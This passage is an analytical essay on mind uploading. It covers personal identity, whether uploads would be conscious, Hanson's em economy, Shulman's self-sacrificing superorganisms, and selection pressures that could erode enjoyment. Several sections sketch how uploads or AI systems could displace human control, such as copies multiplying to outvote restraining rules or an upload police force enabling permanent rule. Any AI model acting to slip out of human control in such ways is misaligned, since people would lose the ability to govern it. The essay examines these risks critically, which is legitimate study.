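In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about whether a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of these, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives and 54.2% the view that the person dies, while 18.4% gave some other answer. Many had volunteered for extra questions, but the split was similar among those randomly assigned this question. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed the survey.

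This result is more surprising because the psychological account of personal identity was their most popular answer, with 43.7%, against 19.1% for the biological account. Some philosophers who think that psychology makes a person who she is must therefore doubt that she could survive as an upload. They may think an upload wouldn't be conscious, or they may accept the branching argument.

Respondents to the same survey also answered a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. On this question, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. The copy has a living brain, so doubts about computers may explain part of the difference from the uploading results. But the uploading question didn't distinguish gradual replacement from an instant scan, and Chalmers's arguments suggest that some people would answer differently for each.

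Neuroscientists are also divided on whether a person could run on other hardware. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,657 of them for *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*. About 64% agreed that all mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain, but only 34.69% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run in different physical materials. These figures may not represent the field, because only 1.39% of the researchers who received the invitation responded.

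Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that the structure of a well-preserved brain would be enough to make a working emulation, and the median estimate was about 40%. The estimate is about whether the technology could work, so someone could answer 100% and still believe the emulation would be a different person.

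Religious beliefs seem to affect public attitudes to uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* surveyed 1,007 people and found that moral approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. But disapproval doesn't show whether people think the person survives uploading. They may disapprove because they think it kills, or because they think it works and nobody should live forever.

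None of these surveys can show whether people would survive uploading, but they suggest that a government would be rash to treat the matter as settled, especially since the risk differs from that of ordinary surgery. If an operation kills one patient in 100, a country that performs it on everyone loses 1% of its people. But if a minister thinks there's a 30% chance that uploading preserves the person, she should expect that either everyone who uses the same method will survive or, more likely, nobody will. Starting with a few volunteers wouldn't help, because nobody could tell from the results whether they had survived.

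### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload of the minister could be conscious but a different person, as a twin would be, or it could have no experiences at all. Chalmers divides theories of consciousness into biological ones, on which only living things can be conscious, and functionalist ones, on which any system with the right organisation can be. He favours functionalism. Nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, or how neurons do.

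Chalmers supports this with another version of Dave's operations. As surgeons replace Dave's neurons, his consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would end a full mental life, which seems incredible. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see only in black and white but still praise the sunset and believe what he said. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that someone could be so wrong about his own experience while his mind worked normally. He concludes that consciousness would stay.

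This argument is strong against anyone who trusts what people report about their experiences. But each circuit does exactly what the neurons it replaced did, so Dave would praise the sunset no matter what he experienced. A biological theorist can say that, as the operations proceed, his words gradually stop reflecting his experience.

The same difficulty limits a test that Schneider proposes. She would put chips in the brain areas responsible for consciousness and see whether patients reported that something was missing. If they did, that kind of chip would have failed the test. If they didn't, the chip might support consciousness, or it might just produce the same reports without it.

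Even functionalists need to know how closely an upload must copy the brain. According to *Biostasis*, some researchers think reproducing what each relevant component does with its inputs would be enough. Others think the parts of the computer would have to affect one another physically as neurons do, which might require special hardware. An upload might therefore be conscious on one machine and not on another, even if it said the same things on both.

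If uploads aren't conscious, nobody controls a world that they run, in the sense that most people care about. They might still pursue the minister's goals, much as a trust can carry out a dead woman's instructions for centuries. Unlike a trust, they could also revise the instructions and command an army. Any remaining biological humans might defer to the uploads because they believed them to be their friends and parents.

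Chalmers expects that doubting whether uploads are conscious will come to seem like doubting whether people of another ethnicity are, which would make it hard to raise the alarm if uploads were not conscious. Denying uploads a vote could be a terrible injustice if he is right about consciousness. If he is wrong, giving them one would shift influence from people with experiences to machines without any.

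Schneider adds that if chips can't support consciousness, people who want to keep up with AI can replace only so much of their brains before they stop being conscious, while AI systems have no such limit. The most intelligent beings on Earth might then have no experiences, and anyone who wanted to remain conscious would have to accept being less capable than those beings.

### Who can accept a world of uploads

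People who count humanity's heirs as humanity can accept rule by uploads even if nobody survives being uploaded. The minister's upload can be an heir without being the same person as the minister, just as her daughter can. People who hold this view may still care whether uploads are conscious, because a world without experiences would lack much of what Bostrom, for one, wants to preserve.

People who care about those now alive can't take this view. If uploading kills, then once everyone has uploaded, the people whose influence they wanted to protect are all dead, even if the uploads carry out those people's plans faithfully. People with this concern could accept the change only if everyone had knowingly agreed to be replaced.

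A stranger consequence of the biological view is that humanity can lose power even if the same people stay in office. If uploading preserves the person, the minister keeps her office over the weekend, and so does every other official who uploads. But humanity has lost power, because these people are no longer biological humans. A defender of the view could accept this, since a citizen who emigrates and changes nationality also remains the same person.

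These differences also affect how to describe uploads in 2100 who remember attending school in the twentieth century. If they are the people who attended those schools, a very old generation has chosen not to step down. If they aren't, those people are dead, and the uploads use their names and remember events that the uploads never experienced, such as a parent's funeral.

### Imitations trained on a person's records

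A company could also train an AI model to talk like the minister, using her emails, speeches and diaries rather than a copy of her brain. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student who studies intelligence in brains and machines at MIT's McGovern Institute, says such a model might one day be good enough to act as a "digital descendant". She treats whole-brain emulation as a separate possibility.

An imitation of the minister, like the language model trained on a diary, would lack whatever her records left out. If she had defended a tax in public for ten years but privately decided to abolish it, the imitation would keep defending the tax, and her colleagues would find the imitation convincing. *Biostasis* notes that copying only outward behaviour may not be enough to revive someone, because first-person experience is usually thought to depend on what happens inside the brain.

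The line is less clear if the records are very detailed. Chalmers describes "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI works backwards from writings, videos, genes, brain scans and other people's memories to something close to the original mind. If it rebuilt Einstein this way, an optimist would say that Einstein himself was back, as if from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that the AI had made a copy.

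Today's imitations are nowhere near that, but they can affect who holds power without preserving anyone. A party could keep an imitation of a dead leader as an adviser and announce each week what she "thinks" about the budget. Whoever chose its training records could leave out the years when she disagreed with the party, and whoever ran it could adjust its answers. Members who had trusted her for decades might vote accordingly, which would give influence to the people who maintained the model.

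## Whether competition would change enhanced and uploaded people

Suppose the finance minister is still the same person after uploading. Competition could still change what becomes of her. If she copies herself, the copies will start to differ as they lead separate lives. Some will lose interest in music and spend their evenings working. If those copies earn more and use the money to make further copies, most of the minister's copies will eventually not care for music, although nobody planned this.

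This is natural selection applied to software. It happens whenever minds differ, pass their differences on to their copies and multiply at different rates because of those differences. Uploads could therefore keep all their power but gradually stop loving, joking and making art, which is a problem for anyone who counts uploads as humanity because they do these things.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

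In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and compete in lightly regulated markets, then uses standard economics to work out the details.

Ems would earn little because they are easy to copy. If an em lawyer earned ten times what her hardware cost to run, making more copies of her would be profitable until there were so many that the wage fell. Hanson expects almost all wages to drop to within about four times the cost of hardware once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who could compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

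In Hanson's scenario, all the copies of one original person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. With about eight billion people to choose from, that is one original in eight million. Hanson compares these originals to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. A typical em, or uploaded person, runs at 1,000 times human speed and works perhaps 12 hours of each day it experiences. After a few centuries of experience, its mind becomes too inflexible to compete and it retires.

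Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Many spurs do a single task that takes about an hour. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they give up the chance to learn from their work.

Ordinary humans earn no wages in this economy and live off what they own. In a post on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks they would enjoy immense prosperity, and complains that only about 2% of the book is about them. If the economy doubled every month and a woman's shares kept pace, the shares would be worth about 4,000 times as much after a year. But a typical em would experience 1,000 years in that time, and em society would have to respect her property throughout. Hanson says that instability among the ems could limit how long humans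 live.

Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. That looks unlikely now, because AI is advancing much faster than research on uploading. Ems would probably have to compete with AI systems as well as with each other, so they would be under even more pressure than he describes.

### Whether ems would have good lives

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to be ems. Their wages would barely cover their costs, but they would not have to suffer hunger, sickness, exhaustion or pain. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, and many would still fall in love. An em who made a spur would see its end as a part of her life that she had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death.

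In a passage that Caplan quotes in another Econlib post (2016), Hanson points out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. Wages would also be more equal than they are today. According to a further passage on Econlib, highly skilled ems could be as plentiful as any others, so their skills would no longer earn them much extra.

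The ems' own satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Employers would mostly copy people who coped well with 12-hour days. Most ems would then say in a survey that they liked their lives, even if most people alive today would be miserable in their place. Their satisfaction could still be real, since someone can love work that her neighbour would hate. But humanity would have changed a great deal, even if no individual had, because so few kinds of people would be left.

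Caplan thinks selection would go further than Hanson allows. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who would serve without complaining. Ems would then differ little from other AI systems, and he considers it silly to discuss ems' love lives.

Hanson predicts instead that ems would tend to be married, religious and extraverted, because people like that are more productive. This is partly a disagreement about what makes a good worker. Even if Hanson is right, these traits might survive only where they were useful. Marriage, for example, may help someone stay productive for forty years, but it is hard to see how it would help a spur that exists for an hour.

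### Losing enjoyment and consciousness

According to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Bostrom warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition among uploads could remove most happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

The argument depends on how much time and computing power uploads would spend on enjoyment, such as telling jokes and playing games. Among humans, these activities may be worth the time because they help people learn and make friends. If uploads could get the same benefits with fewer resources, perhaps by copying a colleague who already had the skill, play would use up resources for no added benefit. Uploads who edited out their wish to play could then make more copies of themselves than those who kept it.

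The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 interview on the ForeCast podcast. He compares enjoyment to holidays. A demanding employer might give workers just enough time off to stay productive, and would give none to digital minds that didn't need it. He worries that enough competition could eliminate joy, beauty and love in the same way.

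Consciousness could disappear too if uploads didn't need it for their work. An upload might use an ordinary program to replace the part of her mind that does accounts, and later replace the parts that plan and negotiate. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement is not very reassuring here, because it assumes exact substitutes, whereas competing uploads would choose new parts because they worked differently. Competition would help preserve consciousness if good judgement required it, but nobody knows whether that is so.

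A small advantage could be enough for uploads without enjoyment to take over. Suppose they are 1% of the population and multiply 10% faster than everyone else in each period. There is one of them for every 99 others at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each time. After *n* periods it is

ratio = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

They make up 99% of the population when the ratio reaches 99. This requires 1.1ⁿ to equal 99 × 99, or 9,801, so

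*n* = ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 96.4

They therefore pass 99% in the 97th period.

| Periods | Share of the population without enjoyment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 97 | 99% |

If a period were a human generation of 25 years, this would take more than 2,400 years. Uploads could make copies much more often, so it would take about eight years with a period of one month, and less than two with a period of one week. Even with an advantage of 1%, it would take 924 periods, or about 18 years if each lasted a week.

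The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same, which may be wrong. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), points out that when one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it. Plankton compete fiercely in much the same conditions across the ocean, yet they have never become a single species. Uploads without enjoyment might likewise become easier to outwit as they became more common. If their advantage disappeared once they made up 60% of the population, their share would stop growing, and the other 40% could keep their capacity for enjoyment.

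### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman thinks competition would favour uploads willing to die for their group. He calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. In the abstract of his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compares such groups to social insects.

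People work much better at some times than at others. A superorganism could save a copy of an accountant at her sharpest and start a fresh one for every short task. Each copy would work for less than an hour and then accept deletion, which would free the hardware for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. An upload who wanted to go on living would have to pay for hardware even while she was tired or bored.

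An uploaded person might be unable to pay for the hardware she runs on. Suppose she earns £1 an hour and a superorganism's copies earn £3 an hour on the same hardware. The superorganism can outbid her, and once the rent rises above £1 an hour, she can't afford to keep running.

A superorganism could also improve its members by experiment. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but the group could delete the failures and copy the best. It could also test a copy's loyalty in staged situations, then run that copy only briefly so its values had no time to change.

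In war, members of a superorganism might accept losses that nobody else would. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival by striking first but would suffer 90% casualties when the rival hit back. For people who valued their own lives, this would be a disaster. A superorganism could replace its dead members by copying the survivors, so it might see the losses as no worse than its everyday deletions. Countries that banned superorganisms might have to choose between lifting the ban and falling behind.

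Some people might join willingly. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connection is what matters in survival could see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy carried on. Shulman adds that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies took up her plans.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that contracts, trade and property rights would achieve most of the same gains. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. He thinks shared values would take a lot of effort to maintain, because copies who adapted to different jobs would start to want different things and would be hard to merge again. Specialists might also do each job better than copies of a single em.

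Hanson is persuasive about the size of these groups, since people have rarely shared values closely in anything much larger than a team or a firm. But most copies would have short lives in either case, and those who refused to end on schedule would not fare much better under his alternative. He admits there would be some selection for ems who accepted such deals peacefully, though less than devotion to a superorganism would require.

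### Handing over a little more thinking

People who merged with AI could change in a similar way without making copies of themselves, because they can imitate a rival's habits within weeks. For example, one of two lawyers competing for clients might let her AI system draft routine letters, which gives her time to take on more cases. The other does the same and also lets his system decide which cases to accept. She then has to let her system make that decision too, or lose clients to him.

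Suppose each of them hands over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year. After *n* years, each still makes 0.9ⁿ of their original decisions, which is less than half after seven years and less than a tenth after 22. Neither gains an advantage over the other, since both have made the same changes, but either would have lost business by stopping alone.

Genetic enhancement would change people more slowly, because each step takes a generation. But a trait could spread through the population without natural selection. If parents expected others to choose embryos for ambition at the expense of warmth, many might do the same for their own child's sake, and most of the next generation could be more ambitious and less warm.

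Carlsmith thinks it should be possible, in principle, to stop a race that harms everyone in it. Both lawyers would be happier if they kept more of their work, so a rule that limited both would help both. Carlsmith hopes better technology will make such agreements easier to make and keep.

Someone who only wants to grow is much harder to bargain with. Carlsmith imagines people who want to fill space with gardens, and rivals who only want to spread as fast as possible. The rivals might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster. The gardeners couldn't match that speed without burning the resources they wanted for gardens, and the rivals would have no reason to agree to slow down.

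The gardeners could compete as hard as their rivals now and plant gardens once they were safe. Carlsmith thinks this can fail if the winning strategy involves things they can't accept, such as exploiting workers. Editing one's own mind adds another risk. If a woman removed her love of music to win more work and planned to restore it later, she would be relying on a future self who didn't miss it to do so.

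She might avoid this by leaving the competition to AI systems. Carlsmith notes that such systems could work for human values even after human labour was no longer competitive. Her mind could then stay as it was, but she would be in much the same position as the passive owners Sutskever worries about.

### Competition as the source of human values

People have always changed under selection, and few regret that their ancestors changed. Millidge goes further and argues that fierce competition produced human values. People who cooperated could defeat people who fought alone, so kindness and friendship helped them survive. Anger helped too, because it led them to punish cheats. He thinks competing AI systems might develop something similar.

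Millidge lists conditions that make this more likely. The competitors need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain a bully. They also need to communicate, gain from trade and remember how others have treated them. And they can't be clever enough to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, because then they would have no use for general rules such as "don't steal".

Uploads might not meet these conditions. A superorganism with a billion loyal copies could be stronger than any coalition against it. Millidge also considers minds that merge instead of trading, and monitoring so good that nobody can deceive anyone. Many of the values that protect people from cheats would then have no purpose. A spur that exists for an hour can't build its own reputation, but its clan can, so cooperation between clans might outlast kindness towards individual spurs.

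Carlsmith answers the argument from history with a story about fish. A small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which can create a big fish that will eat the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process produced it, but that is no reason for it to create the big fish. Humans can likewise value what competition has made of them and still want to stop it from making anything else.

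An advantage of Millidge's reply is that it works even if nobody is in control. For the same reason, it doesn't show that people would keep their influence, even if competition preserved kindness.

### Limits on copying and editing

Uploads might voluntarily limit how they copied and edited their minds, for example by promising to make no more than ten copies each and never to alter what they enjoyed. But suppose 99% of uploads keep the promise and the other 1% multiply 10% faster because they break it. The same calculation as before shows that after 97 periods, 99% of uploads would ignore the limits. Voluntary limits would last only if everyone kept them or somebody enforced them.

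Enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors find one in ten of the unlicensed copies each period and put them into storage. Relative to everyone else, the number still running is then multiplied each period by

1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

so their share slowly falls. If the inspectors find only one in twenty, the figure is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. The unlicensed copies still take over, but they need 209 periods instead of 97. A tax that cancelled the advantage would also work, and it would be less harsh on copies who never asked anyone to make them.

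Enforcement would be difficult because the inspectors would have to work fast. If a period lasted a week, they would have to find a tenth of the unlicensed copies every week. Humans probably couldn't do that, so the inspectors would have to be uploads or AI systems. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

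Shulman suggests that a government could use a superorganism as its police, making billions of copies of one trusted upload, perhaps one for every other resident. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before its views could drift. Countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams containing copies from every side. Shulman says that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state, and whoever chose the original upload and gave the orders would have enormous power over which it did.

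Some people fear that even this would not be enough, since selection happens wherever things vary and multiply. According to Carlsmith, the most pessimistic think that ending competition would take a kind of totalitarianism at every level of society. He is disturbed by how severe the restrictions might have to be, but he points out that governments might need to stop only a few kinds of competition, as they do in today's economies. For instance, a law could forbid removing an upload's capacity for enjoyment and still let uploads compete to design the best bridge.

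All these limits depend on people who want them and can impose them. If competition had already run for decades, many voters and officials would be copies who had multiplied because they had no such limits, and they would have little reason to introduce any. Relying on those copies to restore human control would make the plan circular. People can avoid this by acting while they still have control, before uploads start to multiply.

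Shulman recommends choosing, testing and training the first uploads for benevolence. He warns that selection could otherwise produce a population with quite inhuman values before anyone set up a world government. Anna Salamon likewise describes uploading as "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman.

There might not be much time to agree on the rules. If the number of uploads who copied themselves without limit grew 10% a month relative to the rest of the population, they would go from 1% of the population to 10% in about two years and become a majority in just over four. If each copy had a vote and the negotiations took five years, these uploads could vote down the rules meant to restrain them.
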